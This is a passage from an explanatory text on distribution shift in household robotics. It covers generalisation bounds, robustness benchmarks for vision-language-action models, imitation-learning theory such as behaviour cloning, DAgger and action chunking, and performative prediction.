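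Real changes often mix these types. Guests at a gathering stand in groups and partly hide each other, which changes both what images of people look like and how common they are. In a hallway so dark that a person and a coat stand produce the same image, the probability that the image shows a person depends on how many people are in the house, so label shift changes P(y|x) too. The distinction still matters in practice because old labels remain correct under covariate shift, but under concept shift they train the robot to respond wrongly, and collecting more of them makes the problem worse.

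### Why a guarantee needs an assumption about the new home

Suppose none of the training images show a room by candlelight, and a buyer's home is lit only by candles. Imagine two worlds where the correct answers are the same for every training image but opposite for every candlelit one. The training data have the same distribution in both worlds, so the engineers cannot tell which world they are in, and any given training set leads to the same detector. On each candlelit image, that detector is right in one world and wrong in the other. Its error rates in the two worlds therefore add to 100%, so in at least one of them it does no better than a coin toss.

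This argument holds for any number of training images. We reject the second world because we assume that turning off the lights does not change whether something is a person or furniture. That is an assumption about how the two distributions are related, and the images did not supply it. Every guarantee under shift depends on some assumption of this kind, and the two bounds below use different ones.

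### The total variation bound

Assume that the labelling rule P(y|x) is the same in both places and that the loss is between 0 and 1. The detector's expected loss on an image x is then the same number f(x) wherever the robot took the image, and the risks differ only because the images have different frequencies:

R_Q − R_P = Σ f(x) · (Q(x) − P(x))

The sum is largest if f(x) is 1 on every image that is more common in the new home and 0 on all others. In that case it equals Q(A) − P(A), where A is the set of images that are more common in the new home. No other event has a larger difference in probability, so this is the total variation distance TV(P, Q) between the two distributions of images. It follows that

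R_Q ≤ R_P + TV(P, Q)

Suppose the detector errs on 1% of people who walk and 20% of wheelchair users, and that wheelchair users make up 1% of the people in the training data. Its error rate on that data is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 20% = 1.19%. In a retirement complex where wheelchair users make up 10% of encounters, the rate is 0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 20% = 2.9%. If each group looks the same in both places, the total variation distance is 9 percentage points, the increase in the share of wheelchair users. The bound allows an error rate of up to 1.19% + 9% = 10.19%.

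The actual rise is 1.71 points, which is 9% of the 19-point gap between the two groups' error rates. The bound is much looser because it uses no information about this detector. It must also hold for a detector that is never wrong about people who walk and always wrong about wheelchair users, whose error rate would rise by the full 9 points.

Neither average shows how the errors are divided between wheelchair users and people who walk. In both the training data and the retirement complex, the detector errs on 20% of wheelchair users and 1% of people who walk. Wheelchair users account for 1% of encounters and 17% of errors in the training data, and for 69% of errors in the retirement complex. Choosing a detector by its average error on the training distribution can make things worse for them. A second detector that errs on 35% of wheelchair users and 0.8% of people who walk looks slightly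 better than the first on the training distribution, with an average error of 1.14%, but it is wrong 4.2% of the time in the retirement complex.

For camera images, the total variation distance is usually too large to be useful. If a home has wallpaper that appears nowhere in the training data, the event "this wallpaper is visible" has probability close to 1 in that home and 0 in the training data. The distance is then close to 1, and the bound permits any error rate, even if the wallpaper has no effect on the detector.

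### The domain adaptation bound

In 2010, Shai Ben-David and co-authors published a bound that counts only differences that could matter to the detectors under consideration. For every detector h in a class of candidates and the 0–1 loss,

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

The first term on the right is the risk in the old homes, which engineers can estimate from their labelled images. The second compares how often two candidates disagree with each other. Take any pair of candidates, find the share of images on which they give different answers in the old homes and in the new one, and subtract. The term ½ d(P, Q) is the largest such difference over all pairs. The last term, λ, is the smallest total of old and new risk that any single candidate achieves:

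λ = min over h′ of ( R_P(h′) + R_Q(h′) )

To prove the bound, let h* be the candidate with this smallest total. In the new home, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or the two disagree, so R_Q(h) is at most R_Q(h*) plus their rate of disagreement there. That rate is at most ½ d(P, Q) higher than in the old homes. In the old homes, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most R_P(h) + R_P(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

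Engineers can estimate the second term without any labels from the new home. They train a classifier to tell images of the old homes from images of the new one. The classifier must answer "new" either exactly where some pair of candidates disagrees or exactly where that pair agrees. If the best such classifier mislabels 30% of the old images and 30% of the new ones, the term is 1 − 0.3 − 0.3, or 40 percentage points. The estimate is too low if training fails to find the best classifier. Sinha and colleagues summarise the theory as linking the loss of performance to how well a classifier can distinguish the two sets of data.

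With a simple class of detectors, the second term can be much smaller than the total variation distance. If no detector in the class responds to wallpaper, for example, new wallpaper does not increase the term. But large networks can represent almost any rule, including two detectors that disagree only in rooms with that wallpaper, so for them the term is often close to 1 again.

The term λ causes a different problem, because nobody can measure it without labels from the new home. Suppose people raise a palm in 10% of interactions, meaning "stop" in the old homes and "come here" in the new one. If the images have the same distribution in both, d(P, Q) is zero. A robot that made no mistakes in the old homes then has zero for its first two terms, but is wrong in 10% of interactions in the new home. Any single rule is wrong about the palm in one of the two places, so λ is at least 10 percentage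 points.

Some methods inspired by the bound learn an internal description of images in which old and new homes look alike. These reduce the second term but can increase λ. In the gathering example, the share of images with a person rises from 5% to 40%. If the descriptions have exactly the same distribution in both places, any detector that uses them reports a person equally often in both. Its error rates in the two places must then add up to at least 35 percentage points, however good the original images were, so λ is at least 35 points.

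### What altered scenes do to robot models

Neither bound predicts how much performance a particular robot will lose, so researchers measure it. Most recent tests concern vision-language-action models, large networks that map camera images and a spoken or written instruction to robot actions. Many build on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 40 tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except for barely visible changes in the objects' starting positions. A model can therefore score over 90% by memorising movements.

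*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, four of them versions of the openly available OpenVLA, changing one aspect of the scene at a time. In unaltered scenes, the models succeeded in 76.5% to 97.6% of episodes. The table gives the drop in success rate in percentage points, with averages calculated from each model's results.

| What changed | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss |
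|---|---|---|
| Position, angle or distance of the outside camera | 62 | 19 to 91 |
| Starting pose of the robot arm | 60 | 45 to 88 |
| Noise or blur in the images | 40 | 10 to 70 |
| Extra objects, or a moved target | 30 | 15 to 61 |
| Lighting | 30 | 6 to 72 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 14 to 50 |
| Textures of the table and background | 23 | 3 to 65 |

The total variation distance is at or near 1 for most of these changes, because the original tests hardly ever include a moved camera or a new table texture. The bound therefore allows the same complete collapse in performance in each case, although one model lost 3 points from new textures and 79 from camera changes.

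That model used only the outside camera. An otherwise similar version with a second camera on the robot's wrist succeeded in 60% of episodes after camera changes, compared with 17% for the model without the wrist camera. The wrist camera moves with the hand, so its view of the object stays much the same when the outside camera moves or the light changes. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside view, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of episodes.

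The fairly small loss from rewording is weak evidence that the models follow instructions. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT, one of the stronger models, an empty instruction, and its success on one group of ten tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the models often still went for the original one. A household robot with this fault could bring soup even when its owner had asked for tomato sauce or given no instruction.

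Zhou and colleagues found the same kind of memorisation for positions. When they removed the target object, the model reached for the object's usual place and closed its gripper on air. Success rates for OpenVLA and π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, fell to zero once the object was more than 0.2 of the simulator's units from its usual place. The success rate for the newer π0.5 did not fall to zero until about 0.4 units.

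A new home changes many things at once. Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes, and it generally did worse than the separate effects would predict. For example, if one change leaves 60% of the original success rate and another leaves 80%, independent effects would together leave 48%. Testing one change at a time is therefore likely to understate the loss in a real home.

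### Faults in the tests themselves

Later work found that some of the published scores measure more than their labels indicate. According to *Flex-π* (2026), the released LIBERO-Plus program builds each instruction from a file name, so settings for the camera and the robot's starting position end up in the text the model receives. For example, one instruction to put the soup in the basket ended with "view 0 0 100 2 4 initstate 0". *La-JEPA* (2026) counts 8,493 affected variants out of 10,030. Scores for "camera changes" from this program therefore reflect both the camera change and a garbled instruction. The effect is probably small for a model that ignores its instructions and could be larger for one that follows them.

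LIBERO-PRO has the opposite problem. *RageVLA* (2026) explains that the usual programs for running it take the instruction from a file name that the test leaves unchanged. A model may therefore receive the original wording when it is being tested on new wording, and the old instruction when it is being tested on a new task. The leaderboard doesn't show which entries this affects. π0.5 still did poorly in an independent test that supplied the correct new instruction, completing an average of 26% of the changed tasks.

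### Whether newer models have closed the gap

The best overall scores have risen since the original LIBERO-Plus tests, in which the highest total for a model trained only on ordinary scenes was 69.6%. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports 86.7% under the same condition. Several of the newer systems, including ZimaBlue, are world-action models, which learn to predict how a scene will change as well as what to do.

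Most of the remaining losses come from a few kinds of change. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a model that succeeds in 98.2% of unaltered episodes and 96.2% of those with a new starting pose, which was one of the most damaging changes a year earlier. Its success rate falls to 58.4% after changes in layout and 60.9% after camera changes, where the best competitor reaches about 76%. Training on altered scenes also helps. It raised the success rate of the model in *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) from 80.2% to 91.8%, though the second figure no longer measures performance on unfamiliar changes.

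*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test with less encouraging results. It applied 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths to seven models, including faults in the robot's sense of its own position and delays in its movements. The models' success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. The best model, π0.5, dropped from 97% to 63%. Blocking part of the camera's view did the most damage, with models keeping an average of 33% of their original success. They kept 39% when the measured position of the robot's hand was wrong, and 78% when an irrelevant object was added.

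The models have very different weaknesses that don't show up in the averages. Under the strongest motion blur, π0.5 kept 0.5% of its original success rate, while TBD-VLA kept about 68%. OpenVLA-OFT handled paraphrased instructions moderately well but failed almost every time when the instruction included competing text, as might happen if two people speak to the robot at once. A buyer could not infer these differences from the models' scores on ordinary scenes.

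*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested changes made while the robot was already reaching for an object, as when somebody moves a glass at the last moment. The researchers ran each of 8,000 cases with and without the change, keeping the robot's actions identical up to that point, so that any difference in outcome came from the change itself. The success rates of fourteen models fell by between 11.0 and 25.7 points. MolmoAct2, which had the best success rate after the change, failed in 21% of the cases it had solved without it. Moving the target or its destination, changing the camera and adding sensor noise did the most harm, while a new obstacle or new lighting usually did less.

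Such rankings depend partly on how large the testers make each change. Fei and colleagues moved the camera to as much as twice its original distance and shifted it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, far more than a bump from a vacuum cleaner would move it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *RoboCasa-Shift* that different changes with the same severity level are not physically equivalent. They also show that individual outcomes can change while the average stays the same. After one small camera rotation, a model's success rate over 80 matched household episodes did not change, but four episodes switched from success to failure and four from failure to success.

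Their study also suggests that these models are far from handling ordinary housework. The model was tested on 16 simulated kitchen tasks it had seen in training. It succeeded at least 12 times in 20 on only four of them, and it completed the others too rarely for a test of robustness to be worth running. Two other models succeeded once and twice in 40 attempts.

### Tests on real robots

The evidence so far suggests that real robots respond to such changes much as simulated ones do. Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum V2*, simulated 19 kinds of change in 28 tasks and found strong correlations with results on real hardware. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, conclude from earlier benchmarks that generalist robot policies are usually more sensitive to the camera's viewpoint and the starting positions of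 robot and objects than to lighting and background. Their own 2,331 real trials covered only three tasks and three factors, which shows why large physical tests are rare. By choosing the most informative trial each time, they typically needed 20–40% fewer trials than random selection would.

*Ego Guidance* (2026) found a different order in a small test on a real robot running π0.5. The robot had to move a cucumber and hand over a flower, with ten trials for each task in each condition. It succeeded in 18 of 20 trials in the original setting, 12 of 20 under different lighting, 9 of 20 against a different background and 7 of 20 with a similar object next to the target, such as a carrot beside the cucumber. Even with so few trials, the drop from 18 to 7 is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Extra objects did comparatively little harm in simulation, but LIBERO-Plus picks them at random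 from a collection of 416. Few of those resemble the target as closely as a carrot resembles a cucumber, while kitchens contain many pairs that similar.

Camera position is also a problem on real robots. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a robot attempted a task with a headphone stand while the camera was in positions absent from its training data. A policy trained on images from several other positions succeeded in 5 of 30 trials, and an improved training method raised this to 14. With the improved method, the robot succeeded in all 30 trials of a task with a laptop lid, which is larger and needs less precise alignment.

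### Two cases from public roads

Some of the best-documented failures among members of the public involve driverless taxis. On 20 December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights in a large part of San Francisco, where Waymo operates driverless taxis. Waymo explained in a post a few days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

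Waymo's account supports calling this distribution shift, since a rare situation that the cars had instructions for suddenly became common. The independence assumption also failed. Requests for confirmation cause little trouble when cars make them at unrelated times, but the power cut led many cars to make them at once. No one could have predicted the queue from the average rate of requests on ordinary days.

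In the same month, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles because they could drive past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. This case is harder to classify. School buses stop on American streets every school day, so the recall alone is evidence of a fault in familiar conditions. To show that shift was the cause, Waymo or the regulator would have to compare the buses and stops in these incidents with those in the cars' training and test data.

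## How a robot's own errors change what it sees

A robot can create unfamiliar conditions through its own actions, without an outside event like the San Francisco power cut. If the household robot turns slightly too early at a door and ends up with a wheel against the frame, its camera shows a close-up of painted wood that appears nowhere in its training data. This is policy-induced shift. The robot's actions determine which situations it meets, so two policies running in the same home collect data from different distributions.

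### Behaviour cloning

The simplest way to teach a robot a task is behaviour cloning, or training a policy by supervised learning on recorded demonstrations. Suppose an operator remotely steers the household robot from the kitchen to the living room with a glass of water on its tray. The robot records each camera image together with the operator's command. The engineers use recordings of many such trips to train a network to predict the command from the image, much as they trained the detector to report people. The trained network then steers the robot in place of the operator.

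The literature calls the operator the expert and the situation at each moment the state. Engineers can measure how often the network disagrees with the operator on demonstrations they kept out of training, and a generalisation bound puts an upper limit on how often it disagrees in states that the operator reaches. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that the operator's states are the wrong distribution to use, because the learned policy influences which states it will have to act in.

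Skilful demonstrations can make the problem worse. An operator who never touches a door frame doesn't show the robot how to back away from one. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell saw this in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), when they trained a program to play the video game Super Mario Bros. by copying a near-perfect planner. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The program sometimes got stuck right against one, and more demonstrations did not help because none started from that position.

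### The quadratic bound

Suppose a trip takes T steps, and say the policy slips when it chooses a different command from the one the operator would have chosen. In the states that the operator's commands lead to, the policy slips with probability ε at each step. Each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the robot is off course.

Until its first slip, the robot has done exactly what the operator would have done, so it is still in states that the operator reaches. The probability that the first slip comes at step t is therefore at most ε. In the worst case the robot never recovers and pays 1 for that step and every later one, or T − t + 1 in total. Adding up over all the times at which the first slip could come gives

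expected extra cost ≤ ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this is 5.05 steps per trip. If errors did not affect later states, the expected number of steps would be εT, or 0.1. For a trip of 1,000 steps, the two figures are 500.5 and 1.

A robot can come close to this worst case. If it slips with probability 0.001 at each step and never recovers, it spends an average of 4.9 steps of a 100-step trip off course. About 90% of its trips have no slip, and in the rest it is off course for about half the steps on average.

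The total variation bound from the previous section leads to the same formula. At step t, the robot's states can differ from the operator's only if the robot has already made an error, which has probability at most ε(t − 1). The total variation distance between the two distributions of states is therefore also at most ε(t − 1), so the error rate at step t is at most ε + ε(t − 1), or εt. Summing from 1 to T gives εT(T + 1)/2. The total variation distance was useless for comparing homes in the wallpaper example, but it is useful here because it starts at zero and grows by at most ε per step.

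Ross and colleagues state the bound as T²ε because they assume only that the error rate averages ε over the whole trip. All the risk could then fall on the first step, where a slip would have probability Tε and lead to T steps of error. In the example, this raises the bound from 5.05 steps to 10.

How much harm a mistake does depends on whether the robot can undo it. Let u be the most that one wrong command can add to the cost of the trip if the operator takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that if the policy disagrees with the operator at rate ε on the states the policy itself reaches, its extra cost over a trip of T steps is at most uTε. They start with a trip driven entirely by the policy, then give the operator the last step, the last two, and so on until the operator drives throughout. Each added step changes the expected cost by at most u times the probability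 that the policy and the operator disagree at that step.

If the robot drifts a few centimetres and an operator could steer it back within three steps, u is 3 and the extra cost is at most 0.3. If it tips the glass over, the operator cannot put the water back, so u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. A small ε is also harder to obtain in this second bound, because ε is now the error rate on the robot's own states, while cloning makes the error rate small on the operator's.

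### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed to collect the operator's advice on exactly those states. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

1. The operator drives a few trips, and the engineers train a first policy on them.
2. The policy drives, and the robot records the states it reaches.
3. The operator labels each of these states with the command they would have given there.
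4. The engineers add the new examples to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for N rounds and keep the policy that does best in validation.

The operator can also drive a random share of the steps in the early rounds, so that a bad first policy does not fill the data with states that later policies will never reach.

Ross and colleagues presented DAgger in 2011. Some later papers credit it to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell, but that work proposed two forerunners. One trained a separate policy for each step of the trip, which is impractical for long trips. The other gradually replaced the expert with a random mixture of learned policies, some of them poor.

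The guarantee for DAgger comes from online learning, in which a learner chooses a policy in each round and receives that policy's loss only afterwards. The learner's regret is its average loss minus that of the single policy that would have been best over all the rounds. A no-regret method has regret that goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, even if the losses change unpredictably from round to round, so it needs no fixed distribution. This is the sequential prediction framework that Rosasco recommended for data that are not identically distributed.

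In DAgger, the loss in each round is how often a policy disagrees with the operator on the states that the round's policy reached. Let ε_N be the average loss of the best single policy over all N rounds. When each round's policy is tested on its own states, the average loss is at most ε_N plus the regret, so at least one policy has a loss no higher than that. If N is roughly proportional to uT, that policy's extra cost is at most uTε_N plus a constant, so it grows at most in proportion to T if slips are easy to undo.

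This guarantee is relative to the best candidate policy. If no candidate can imitate the operator in all the unusual situations that the early policies got into, ε_N is large and the bound allows frequent errors. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, meaning one that curves upwards everywhere as the policy's parameters vary. The linear controllers in the experiments met this condition, but deep networks do not. With only a few trips per round, the proof requires on the order of T² rounds, which is 10,000 for the 100-step trip before any constants. Ross and colleagues thought that a finer analysis could reduce this to the order of T.

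In practice they needed far fewer. They taught a program to steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. Each round used about 1,000 labelled images from one lap. With plain cloning, the program kept falling off the track, and more laps from the human expert did not help because those laps were all alike. With the mixture method, it still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 rounds and never after 15.

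A kart that falls off a virtual track is simply put back in the middle, but in a home, the second step of DAgger means letting an unfinished policy control a robot carrying a glass of water among people so that it makes its own mistakes. *Physical AI* notes that attempts on a physical robot take up time, equipment and often a person's effort for supervision and resets, and that a failure may leave the robot in a state from which it cannot continue. Someone must also label the images, and twenty rounds of 1,000 images would take almost 28 hours at five seconds per image. The labels may be poor, because people steer by reacting to how the robot moves and may not know how they would have steered when shown a still image of somebody else's mistake.

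### When longer trips need no extra demonstrations

Because of these drawbacks, most engineers still rely on plain cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) asked in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* whether the quadratic bound limits what can be learned from demonstrations or only reflects one way of analysing the problem.

The dependence on the length of the trip can disappear in a simple case. Suppose the robot chooses from a short list of commands, such as "forward", "left" and "stop", and the operator follows one of N fixed candidate policies. The engineers choose a candidate that matches the operator at every step of n recorded trips. If they count each trip as one example, the earlier bound for faultless records applies. With a million candidates and 10,000 trips, the chosen policy would disagree with the operator at one or more steps on at most 0.17% of the operator's trips, whether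 a trip has 100 steps or 10,000.

The same figure holds for trips that the robot drives. The robot and the operator pass through the same states until their first disagreement, so a trip that would contain a disagreement with the operator driving also contains one with the robot driving. Any later differences in the states don't change the figure, because the calculation already counts the whole trip as lost.

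This is compatible with the quadratic bound, which assumes that the error rate per step stays the same as trips get longer. At a rate of 0.001, about 10% of 100-step trips contain at least one error, compared with 63% of 1,000-step trips. In the simple case, the number of demonstrations limits the share of trips with any error, so the error rate per step has to be lower on longer trips.

Foster and colleagues extend the argument to policies that give a probability for each possible command, as neural networks usually do. The engineers train these with the log loss, which charges ln(1/p) if the policy gave probability p to the command that the operator chose. A probability of 0.99 costs 0.01 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The sum of these charges over a trip depends only on the probability that the policy gives to the operator's whole sequence of commands, which is why a small log loss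 limits errors over entire trips. Let J be the expected total reward of a trip and R the largest reward a trip can earn. With probability at least 1 − δ,

J(operator) − J(policy) ≤ 8R · ln(2N/δ) / n

If the robot earns 1 for delivering a glass and nothing for anything else, R is 1. For a million candidates, 10,000 trips and δ = 0.05, its delivery rate is then at most 1.4 percentage points below the operator's, however long the trip is. If the robot earns 1 for every step on course, R equals T, and the maximum loss grows only in proportion to T and is 1.4 steps on a 100-step trip.

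The result requires the policy to use the same network at every step and the operator to be consistent. A separate policy for each step would make ln N grow with T. If the operator sometimes passes the table on the left and sometimes on the right, the guaranteed gap shrinks only with 1/√n, and with a reward for each step the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T². When both conditions hold, Foster and colleagues prove that no interactive method, including DAgger, can do better for every class of policies. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copy's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

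The theorem also requires the operator's rule to be one of the candidate policies. Physical limits often rule that out. An operator standing in the room can see a toddler behind the sofa, but the robot's camera can't, so no policy that uses the camera alone can match the operator's commands. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) points out that such a robot may be unable to stay on the expert's path, and gives a condition under which efficient learning methods still avoid quadratic growth. Foster and colleagues themselves expect that cloning is unstable in practice, and that interaction helps, for reasons the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to capture.

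### Why continuous commands are harder

Robots rarely choose from a short list of actions. If the operator sets a wheel's speed to 0.3127 metres per second and the policy outputs 0.3128, that counts as an error. By this measure the policy errs at practically every step, so ε is 1 and the bounds above permit any cost. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that more data need not help. For some simple functions, the typical size of the error can shrink in proportion to 1/n while the probability of any error stays at 1. Rounding speeds to a grid would make exact agreement possible, but rounding introduces small errors that can grow.

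Small errors can grow exponentially even in a stable system, which is one where the effect of a disturbance shrinks by a constant factor per step. Simchowitz and colleagues show this with a family of problems in which the robot's body is stable both without commands and with the expert in control. From n demonstrations, a learner can reduce its error on the expert's states to some small ε_n. The result concerns learning methods that produce a "simple" policy, meaning one that varies smoothly with the state, uses only the current state, and either has no randomness or adds noise that does not depend on the state. For any such method, the family includes a problem where the error in use over T steps is at least a constant times 1.05ᵀ · ε_n, up to a ceiling that depends on how abruptly the policy may change its commands. For T = 100, 1.05ᵀ is about 131.

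The core of the proof is a pair of systems that look identical in the demonstrations. Suppose two numbers describe the robot and should both be zero: x, its sideways deviation from the path, and y, the tilt of its body. The robot has one command for each, u and v. With one choice of the paper's parameter, the next values are

System 1: x′ = 1.2x + 0.3y + u, y′ = −0.3x + 0.6y + v

System 2: x′ = −0.95x + 0.3y + u, y′ = 0.6y + v

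Without commands, both systems return to zero. In every demonstration, the robot starts with x = 0 and some tilt, and the expert sends u = −0.3y, which cancels the effect of the tilt and keeps x at zero. The recordings are the same for both systems, so the learner cannot use them to determine which one it has. They also contain no examples of what the expert does when x is not zero.

The learner copies u = −0.3y but has to guess how to respond to x, say with u = −0.3y + ax. Each step then multiplies the deviation by 1.2 + a in System 1 and by −0.95 + a in System 2. These factors are always 2.15 apart, so at least one of them is 1.075 or more in size. Even with the best choice of a, an error of a tenth of a millimetre grows to about 14 centimetres in 100 steps. The expert knows which system it is controlling, so it makes the factor zero by using a = −1.2 in System 1 and a = 0.95 in System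 2.

A learner that ignores x (a = 0) also fails. System 1 is stable without commands only because the tilt pulls x back, and the copied command cancels that pull. Sending no commands would be stable in both systems, but the learner would then no longer be imitating the expert and would be penalized for that. Adding noise that does not depend on the state does not help, because two runs with the same noise still drift apart at the same rate. To complete the proof, Simchowitz and colleagues add a separate region where the expert's commands are too irregular to learn exactly, so the learner always makes a small first error.

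The result is worse for a robot that is unstable without commands, such as one that balances on two wheels. Simchowitz and colleagues give examples with many state variables where the error in use grows like 2ᵀ for every method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations, however complicated its policy.

For stable bodies, there are two ways to avoid this problem. One is to use a policy that is not simple in the sense above. The other is to use demonstrations whose states are well spread, with a smooth probability density in every direction around the usual path. With such demonstrations, plain cloning has an error in use at most proportional to T times its error on the demonstrations, plus a term for the thinly covered edges. The constant can be large because it includes 1/(1 − ρ)², where ρ is the fraction of a disturbance that remains after each step under the expert's control. For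 ρ = 0.9, this expression equals 100.

A simulation of one of the hard stable systems supports the first escape. Simchowitz and colleagues compared plain cloning with diffusion policies, which produce a command by starting from random noise and refining it in steps, so that the remaining randomness can depend on the state. They also tried action chunking, in which the policy predicts several commands at once and the robot carries them all out before using a new observation. Plain cloning drifted furthest, a diffusion policy drifted less, and diffusion with chunks of four or eight commands drifted least. As the plain policy trained, its error on held-out demonstrations fell but its deviation in use rose, so an engineer who chose a version by its held-out error would have picked one of the worst.

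Purely random commands eventually outperformed all the learned policies, because the body's own stability kept the resulting deviations from accumulating. This result reflects how contrived the example is more than how robots behave in general. The theorem proves only that errors grow exponentially in some stable systems, and a household robot may not be one of them.

### Action chunks and noisy demonstrations

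In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove guarantees for the two methods named in the title. Both guarantees assume that the system is stable under the expert's control, so the expert recovers from small disturbances.

Action chunking also requires a body that is stable without feedback from the policy, and chunks long enough for deviations to shrink. Within a chunk, the policy does not respond to the robot's deviations, so it cannot respond wrongly, and the body's stability eventually shrinks them. In System 1, with the commands fixed in advance, a sideways deviation first grows to 1.6 times its original size. It falls below its original size after 19 steps and below half of it after 30. A six-step chunk would end with a larger deviation than it started with.

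Engineers usually explain chunking as a way to hide the delay while a large network computes, or to make the robot plan further ahead. Zhang and colleagues do not dispute this, but they show that chunking also helps when the policy observes the full state and imitates an expert with one consistent way of doing the task. They argue that the stability condition is realistic for many robot arms, because when the policy outputs positions for the hand, a fast low-level controller moves the hand there and corrects small disturbances by itself. However, that controller does not stabilise loose objects the arm is carrying, such as a glass sliding off a tray.

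Long chunks also create a risk that these guarantees do not cover, because the systems they apply to contain only the robot. At ten commands a second, a chunk of 30 commands lasts three seconds, in which a robot moving at half a metre per second travels 1.5 metres without using a new image. If a child steps into its path then, something outside the policy has to stop the robot.

When the body is not stable by itself, Zhang and colleagues change the demonstrations instead. While the expert performs the task, the engineers add random noise to some of the commands before the robot executes them, and record what the expert intended in each resulting state. In the two-system example, noise in u pushes x away from zero, and the expert's next commands show whether to respond with a = −1.2 or a = 0.95. The noise pushes the robot in the same directions as a policy's own errors would. The learner needs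 to see corrections in those directions, so the noise does not have to reach every possible state.

They conclude that, in theory, near-optimal imitation does not require repeated rounds of interaction with an expert, as in DAgger. Their simulations partly support this. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, plain cloning with enough noise in the demonstrations performed about as well as the more complex iterative methods. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger sometimes did worse than simple noise because its early policies performed so badly that the states they reached were of little use.

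The noise must be large enough that the expert has to correct for it, yet small enough that the expert can recover every time. If the tray held hot tea, the operator would accept very little noise. Small noise around a good path also produces only nearby mistakes, such as drifting towards the door frame. The demonstrations won't include getting out of the wrong room, which a robot might enter if it misunderstood its instruction.

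### Corrections on real robots

A common compromise between DAgger and plain demonstrations is for the operator to watch the robot and take over by remote control when it is about to fail. The operator gives commands while driving, which is easier than labelling still images, and can prevent most accidents. The data still begin in states the robot reached by itself. But the operator corrects only the mistakes they notice, and the recording shows how to recover from a mistake but may not show which earlier command caused it.

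Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0 and π0.5, combined such corrections with the robot's own practice in a model called π*0.6, published in November 2025. The engineers trained a second network to estimate how well an attempt was going. They then trained the policy on both good and bad actions, each labelled by whether it had made success more likely, and prompted it for good actions when the robot was in use. Real robots made espresso, assembled boxes and folded laundry in homes. On some of the hardest tasks, the company reported, this training more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Because the training combined demonstrations, practice and corrections, it is unclear from these results how much the corrections contributed. Even with its failure rate halved, a household robot that had failed on 10% of its 20 daily trips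 would still fail about once a day.

Engineers have to measure such improvements while the robot is driving itself, because the errors that matter occur in states that recorded demonstrations lack. If they keep the policy fixed and count each trip in an independently chosen home as one example, as Majumdar and colleagues do with environments, they do not need to correct for policy-induced shift, as long as the residents have not adapted to the robot in the meantime.

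The result holds only for the policy that controlled the robot on those trips. After retraining, the new policy gets into different situations, so the old trips are no longer a random sample of the situations it will meet. A manufacturer that wants to claim a failure rate below 1% from 300 trips without a failure, each in a different home, needs another 300 for every version it releases. If it updates the robot monthly, that is 3,600 trips a year.

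## How people change their behaviour in response to the robot

Residents change their habits once they have a robot at home, and they may change them again after each update. Suppose the manufacturer filmed a customer's hallway for a month before delivery, so its engineers know how often people walk through, how fast, and how close to the walls. After the robot arrives, people wait in doorways for it to pass or squeeze by it. After a few weeks of seeing it stop for them, they walk straight across its path. The film doesn't show these reactions because it was made before the robot arrived. Distribution shift that arises because people change their behaviour in response to the robot's policy is called interaction-induced shift.

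Recordings made with an earlier version of the robot can also mislead, because the people in them were responding to that version. Suppose version 1 kept to the left wall, so the residents got used to walking on the right. If engineers test version 2, which keeps to the right, by replaying the recorded walks in a simulator, the simulated residents will walk into the robot and step around the empty space where version 1 used to be. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about traffic. Recordings of pedestrians crossing in front of a slow car don't show what they do when the car accelerates.

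Let D(π) be the distribution of the robot's data when it runs policy π and people have reacted to it. The risk of π is then

R(π) = E[loss(z; π)], where the example z comes from D(π)

A new policy changes how people respond to the robot, as well as which situations the robot gets into, so results from trials of an earlier policy are unreliable for predicting how the new one will perform.

### Stable and optimal policies

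Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. Their example is a bank that expects an applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. For a robot, let L(π, π′) be the expected loss of policy π′ on the data that arise when the robot runs π. The theory distinguishes two goals:

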